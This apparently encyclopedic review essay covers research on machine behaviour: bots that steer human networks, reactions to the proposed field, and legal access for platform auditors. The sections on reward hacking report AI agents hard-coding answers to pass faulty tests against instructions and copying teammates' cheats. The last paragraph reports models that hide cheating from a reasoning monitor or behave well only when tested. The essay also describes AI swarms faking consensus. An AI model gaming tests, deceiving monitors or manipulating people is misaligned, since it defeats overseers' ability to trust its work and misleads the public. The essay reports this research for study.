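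These shares are far larger than the three bots among 17 people in 2017, or the single bot among 16 in 2020. But those bots added noise or rearranged the network, and the bots in the formula do neither. The tit-for-tat bots that failed in 2020 are a closer comparison. In that game too, giving cost half of what the recipient received, and each player began with about 5.4 neighbours, one of them a bot. The formula would require about 39% bots, roughly twice the share among each player's neighbours, so the model would predict the failure. This is only a rough check, since the players' network was uneven and kept changing.

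The 2026 study had no human participants. It simulated people as imitators that copy neighbours who are doing well. Unlike the real players in Christakis's experiments, these imitators don't return favours, wonder about a bot's intentions or cut ties with neighbours who annoy them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that people may change their behaviour in ways other than imitation. They also ran simulations in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, controlled the bots, and again found both a minimum and an optimum. The individuals those bots steered were still simulated, and Fu and colleagues present the work as preparation for experiments with people.

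### Spillovers, goals and consent

Four days after the driving study appeared, Christakis used it in his Economist essay to renew his warning about social spillovers. He also gave examples from outside the laboratory, writing that some users of dating apps enjoy flirting with a virtual partner more than going on a date, which changes who is available for everyone else to meet. He called on governments to evaluate whether AI systems fit human social interests and to provide for more safety testing.

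The driving study gives a good reason to test groups as well as individual users. Automatic steering improved each driver's results on time, earnings and collisions, and the researchers saw the loss of turn-taking only because they watched pairs. The study is weaker evidence for effects on people who never used the technology, because both drivers always had the same assistance. The 2017 experiment comes closer to showing such effects, since its bots affected people who had no bot as a neighbour.

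The essay also describes some of the research inaccurately. Christakis wrote that braking assistance eroded reciprocity, as steering assistance did, and that crashes became more frequent when people drove without assistance afterwards. Shirado and colleagues found that braking assistance made people give way more often, and they report no such rise in crashes. Christakis also retold the story of the selfish bots from The Atlantic, this time with 1,024 people in 64 groups. The 2020 network experiment had those numbers, but none of its bots were selfish. They either gave in every round or played tit-for-tat.

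In *Nicholas Christakis*, a profile that the Swiss think tank Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute published in April 2025, Christakis called the prospect of AI reducing people's ability to work together "extremely concerning", but he thought human groups were more likely to benefit.

If bots can steer a group, someone has to choose the goal. In the experiments, the researchers chose it, and few players would have objected to solving a puzzle or earning more money. Christakis suggested in The Creative Process' interview *Nicholas A. Christakis* that "dumb AI" might help groups confront climate change, reduce racism online or foster innovation within firms. The NOMIS Foundation's *Using Social AI to Modify Collective Behavior in Realistic Networks*, a funder's description of one of his projects, mentions decisions that benefit people and their communities.

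Members of a group may not agree on what benefits them. Employees may not want their manager's idea of innovation, and even cooperation can be harmful, as when companies fix prices at their customers' expense. Fu and colleagues mention "smart governance" and "crowd management" as applications and write about steering people for "the greater good", but they don't discuss who would define it. In The Economist, Christakis at least gave governments the job of judging whether AI systems suit human social interests. He is also aware that others could use bots with worse aims, and co-wrote a 2026 article about malicious AI swarms.

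Christakis came closest to addressing consent when he discussed trust in an October 2025 video interview, the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's *Nicholas Christakis* (2025). He said that people "tolerate and even like the bots" to the extent that they believe the bots are trying to help. But people can tolerate a bot without having agreed to its purpose, and they can be wrong about what that purpose is.

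Players agreed to take part in research, but in the network studies the researchers usually didn't tell them which neighbours were bots. When Shirado and Christakis did identify the bots and their suggestions in 2020, the method still worked, so secrecy may be unnecessary, at least where most of the group shares the bots' aim. Players could turn down any suggestion to drop a neighbour, but the neighbour couldn't refuse to be dropped. Shirado and Christakis describe the method as a form of "decentralized ostracism".

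## How other researchers received the proposed field

### A new discipline or a new label

Iyad Rahwan and Jean-François Bonnefon, who co-wrote "Machine behaviour", differed on how new the proposed field was. Rahwan saw it mainly as a label for existing work. Bonnefon, of the Toulouse School of Economics, went further in CNRS News' *Is a Robot just another "Animal"?* (2019). He argued that outsiders often can't see the rules inside AI algorithms, so scientists must create a new discipline to understand machines, as they once did for animals. Rahwan and colleagues are more cautious in the paper's abstract, where they call for a research agenda that "incorporates and expands upon" computer science.

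In *Machine behavior*, a news report on the paper, Burrows (2019) traced the general idea to 1969, when Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and Nobel laureate, asked whether there could be an "artificial" science that would study artificial objects just as natural science studies natural ones. Burrows presented the paper as a renewal of Simon's call. The coverage was friendly, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the discipline still had to be created.

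Psychologists had also been studying people at computers for decades. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) recommends the review alongside *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction* by Card, Moran and Newell (1983), which it calls a classic. Psychologists in that tradition mostly ask how a person perceives, learns and uses a system, while Simon proposed explaining the machine. Rahwan and colleagues wanted researchers to do both at once because people and machines keep changing each other, and this is probably their best claim to have added something. The framework they borrowed from ethology adds less, since it sorts questions that people in several disciplines were already asking.

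Some press coverage promised far more than the paper did. One example is the headline of a 2019 World Economic Forum article, *To prevent the apocalypse, MIT says to study 'machine behavior'*. The article itself is milder, and its main point is that computer scientists and engineers shouldn't be the only people shaping AI.

A more serious alternative came from behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that explains an organism's behaviour mainly by the consequences of its earlier actions. Lanovaz (2022), in *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior*, proposed "machine behavior analysis" as a fifth domain of that discipline, alongside its philosophy, laboratory research, applied research and professional practice. The new domain would examine how machines interact with and change their surroundings. Two of the arguments for it closely resemble those in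 the Nature review: machines now affect people everywhere, and engineering alone can't explain or control what they do.

Rahwan and colleagues wanted many disciplines to contribute to the field, while Lanovaz wanted one existing discipline to extend its vocabulary and assumptions to machines. One of those assumptions is selectionism, the idea that consequences select behaviours roughly as natural selection selects traits. Selectionism suits some AI systems very well. In reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for good results, consequences select what the system does, and the engineers can inspect the whole history of rewards.

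Behaviour analysis suits other questions less well. If a driverless car edges away from trucks, a behaviour analyst could vary the traffic to find out what triggers the movement, but buyers and regulators also help determine whether the company puts the same software in a million cars. The analyst could stretch selectionism to cover the market too, but would then need economics and law, which is why "Machine behaviour" argues for a multidisciplinary field.

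### What became of the name

Altmetric, a company that measures online attention to research, gave "Machine behaviour", the review by Rahwan and colleagues, a score of 974 in April 2024, when the average for Nature's publications was about 103. It also counted 1,447 readers on Mendeley, a program for storing academic references. Computer scientists were the largest identified group, at 15%, followed by readers in business and management (9%), social sciences (7%), engineering (7%) and psychology (6%). This is roughly the mixed audience Rahwan wanted, though the discipline of 30% of the readers is unknown, and many people save papers they never use.

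Christoph March cited "Machine behaviour" in a 2021 article on what economists can learn from experiments in which people play against computers. In 2026, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* called the paper a "landmark perspective" that laid the foundations for systematic research on machine behaviour.

The work containing that compliment uses a different name for its own subject. It also recommends *A new sociology of humans and machines* by Tsvetkova, Yasseri, Pescetelli and Werner (2024), which it describes as treating autonomous AI systems as participants in social systems, rather than as technologies that act on society from outside. Rahwan's research centre, at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, is called the Center for Humans and Machines. Unlike "machine behaviour", all three names refer to people, which fits Christakis's emphasis in 2019, though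 three names are too few to establish a trend.

The Center for Humans and Machines publishes on a wide range of subjects, not all of them about machines. A 2023 article reports an experiment on how people treat humans and machines when the machine's earnings are at stake, which is research at the review's hybrid scale. Bonnefon, Christakis, Rahwan and Azim Shariff, who all worked on the review, also co-wrote a 2022 article on how citizens of 20 countries would allocate scarce medical resources.

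Language models also gave psychologists a new kind of subject. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) is research on machine behaviour in the review's sense, at the scale of the single machine. Psychologists can do such research without a new field. Much of the work that most resembles the 2019 programme may have started this way, when researchers in an established discipline found that their methods worked on machines.

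### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites Binz and Schulz and classic research on conformity, but neither the 2019 review nor Christakis. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The subjects were AI agents, in this case language models that could read files, write code and test it.

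Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong. Suppose a program has to add two numbers, and the faulty test expects 2 + 3 to equal 6, so every correct program fails. An agent can cheat by writing code that adds normally but returns 6 whenever the inputs are 2 and 3. The agents had instructions not to do this, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. One sentence in the team instructions caused the increase by saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without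 the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison has the same weakness as the old studies of friends who smoke, because a problem that tempts one agent may tempt its teammates too, whether or not they see each other's code. Like Christakis, Vaid dealt with this by controlling what each subject saw. The table shows the share of agents who cheated when the record contained a set number of accepted cheats, with 78 agents per figure.

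| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large in the better test. For the first model, which Vaid used in most of the experiments, it is a rise from 44% to 96%, so the contrast between 4% and 94% overstates the effect of one teammate's cheating.

Agents may have copied the cheat because they took the record as permission, or because it showed them a method that worked. There is evidence for both. When a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code shown was the same. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record called it accepted. But permission can't be the whole explanation. When an AI reviewer rejected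 all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

In the last step, Vaid ran a network experiment similar to those from Christakis's laboratory, but with language models in place of people. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, gave every agent six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it was 12% after three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

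Some of the gap between those last two figures could reflect differences in the problems and the warnings. Vaid chose where to put the first cheater, but after that, an agent's chance of having a cheating neighbour depended on how far cheating had already spread, which varied with both. Cheating also spread on only one of the two problems. On the second, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule.

The total of 20,111 overstates the number of agents because it counts an agent again in each round. The 9,167 in the network experiment were 2,292 agents over four rounds. About four-fifths of the total came from a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model,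 so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Even with these limits, the experiments support one of the review's main arguments. The same model, with the same rule in its instructions, could behave well alone but badly among other agents, which a test of single agents would have missed. Vaid drew on social psychology research on descriptive norms, meaning people's tendency to do what they see others doing. The result is therefore better evidence that the review was right than that it was influential.

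### Swarms that imitate a crowd

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in 2026, has 22 authors, including Christakis and David Rand, who worked with him on the 2011 cooperation experiment. The authors are listed alphabetically except for the first two and the last, so Christakis's position doesn't show what he contributed. The article cites his 2017 experiment but not the 2019 review.

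A malicious swarm, in this article, is a set of AI-controlled accounts that have stable identities, keep a record of past exchanges, work towards a shared goal and adjust to how people respond, with little human supervision. Older botnets were easier to detect because they tended to repeat the same message, whereas the accounts in a swarm can each write differently and fit in with the community they join.

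Schroeder and colleagues warn most strongly about false consensus. People form opinions partly from what others seem to think. When a hundred strangers reach the same view separately, that is some evidence for it, but if one operator runs all hundred accounts, readers may give one opinion the weight of a hundred. Some of them will then repeat it to people who never saw the swarm's posts, which makes the agreement partly real. This is close to what Christakis calls a social spillover.

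It is uncertain how well an AI-run campaign would work, and the article says that its harms are conditional. The best-known earlier campaign was a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this partly reflects the limits of campaigns run by people, and that AI could remove those limits. It may also mean that changing political opinions through social media is hard, in which case cheaper and better messages would have less effect than they fear.

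The 2017 experiment does little to settle this. Schroeder and colleagues cite it for the claim that agents acting locally can affect a whole network. The colouring game did show that, but its players all wanted the same result, and the bots weren't trying to persuade them of anything. Schroeder and colleagues also imagine swarms working at the edge of a network, where political mobilization often begins, whereas the bots with a statistically clear benefit in 2017 were in the centre.

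The first proposed defence is for platforms to watch continuously for accounts whose coordination is statistically unlikely, with outsiders auditing the results. This avoids asking anyone to rule on what is true. But real grassroots movements also post in sudden bursts, and attackers could train swarms to look like them. Users could have optional "AI shields" that label or hide suspicious posts, and platforms could let people prove they are human while posting anonymously. An international network of researchers and civil-society groups, the "AI Influence Observatory", would collect evidence and publish verified reports of incidents.

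Other measures target financial incentives. Platforms often gain from fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest denying revenue to content that swarms spread, publishing audited figures on bot traffic, and excluding noncompliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores. This seems more promising than relying on platforms to act voluntarily, though Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use such powers against platforms they dislike.

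Christakis has often suggested using bots to improve groups, but Schroeder and colleagues doubt that good swarms could simply cancel out bad ones, since well-meaning operators can't ethically use deception and impersonation. They would allow defensive agents only with independent oversight and clear labels, and they call even this perhaps the most perilous of their proposals. By that standard, the undisclosed bots in the laboratory's network studies could not be used on a real platform as they are, though labelled ones might be.

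### Studying platforms from outside

Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to give independent researchers access to data. "Machine behaviour" also supported testing of platforms by outsiders, but warned that US law might punish them for it. That legal risk has since decreased.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2016 on behalf of academics and journalists who wanted to test websites for discrimination. The opinion in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, which became *Sandvig v. Barr* when the Attorney General changed, names two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christopher Wilson and the review's co-author Alan Mislove. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s case summary, *Sandvig v. Barr*, the court decided in 2018 that the Act didn't cover what the plaintiffs planned, except for creating fictitious accounts on employment sites.

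In March 2020 the court ruled that this was legal too, because merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. The judge therefore did not need to decide whether a ban would violate free speech, and dismissed the case as moot. The researchers had got what they wanted, but the ruling came from one judge and other courts could reject it.

The Supreme Court made the protection much firmer in 2021, in Van Buren v. United States. The ACLU's *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing* says the ruling makes clear that violating terms of service is not enough on its own to create liability under the Act. Northeastern University's *Supreme Court ruling clears path for researchers, journalists who test Facebook* reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion cited a brief Mislove and Wilson had signed, which warned that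 a broad reading of the Act could make it a crime to use a pseudonym on Facebook.

Researchers still face some risk. DisputeSoft, a consultancy, pointed out after the 2020 decision that website owners could sue people who break their terms. A company can also close a researcher's accounts, and neither ruling requires it to hand over data. The law now makes it safer to pose as a customer, but it helps much less with the long-term studies of feedback that the review presented as urgent, because those need records of what the algorithm showed people and what they did next.

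Some machines also change their behaviour in response to being watched, a problem that better access would not solve. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor checked a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the monitor's verdict became part of the training reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. A model that detects signs of a test could likewise behave well there and differently elsewhere, so a good result is weaker evidence of its ordinary behaviour than the same result from an animal that does not understand experiments.
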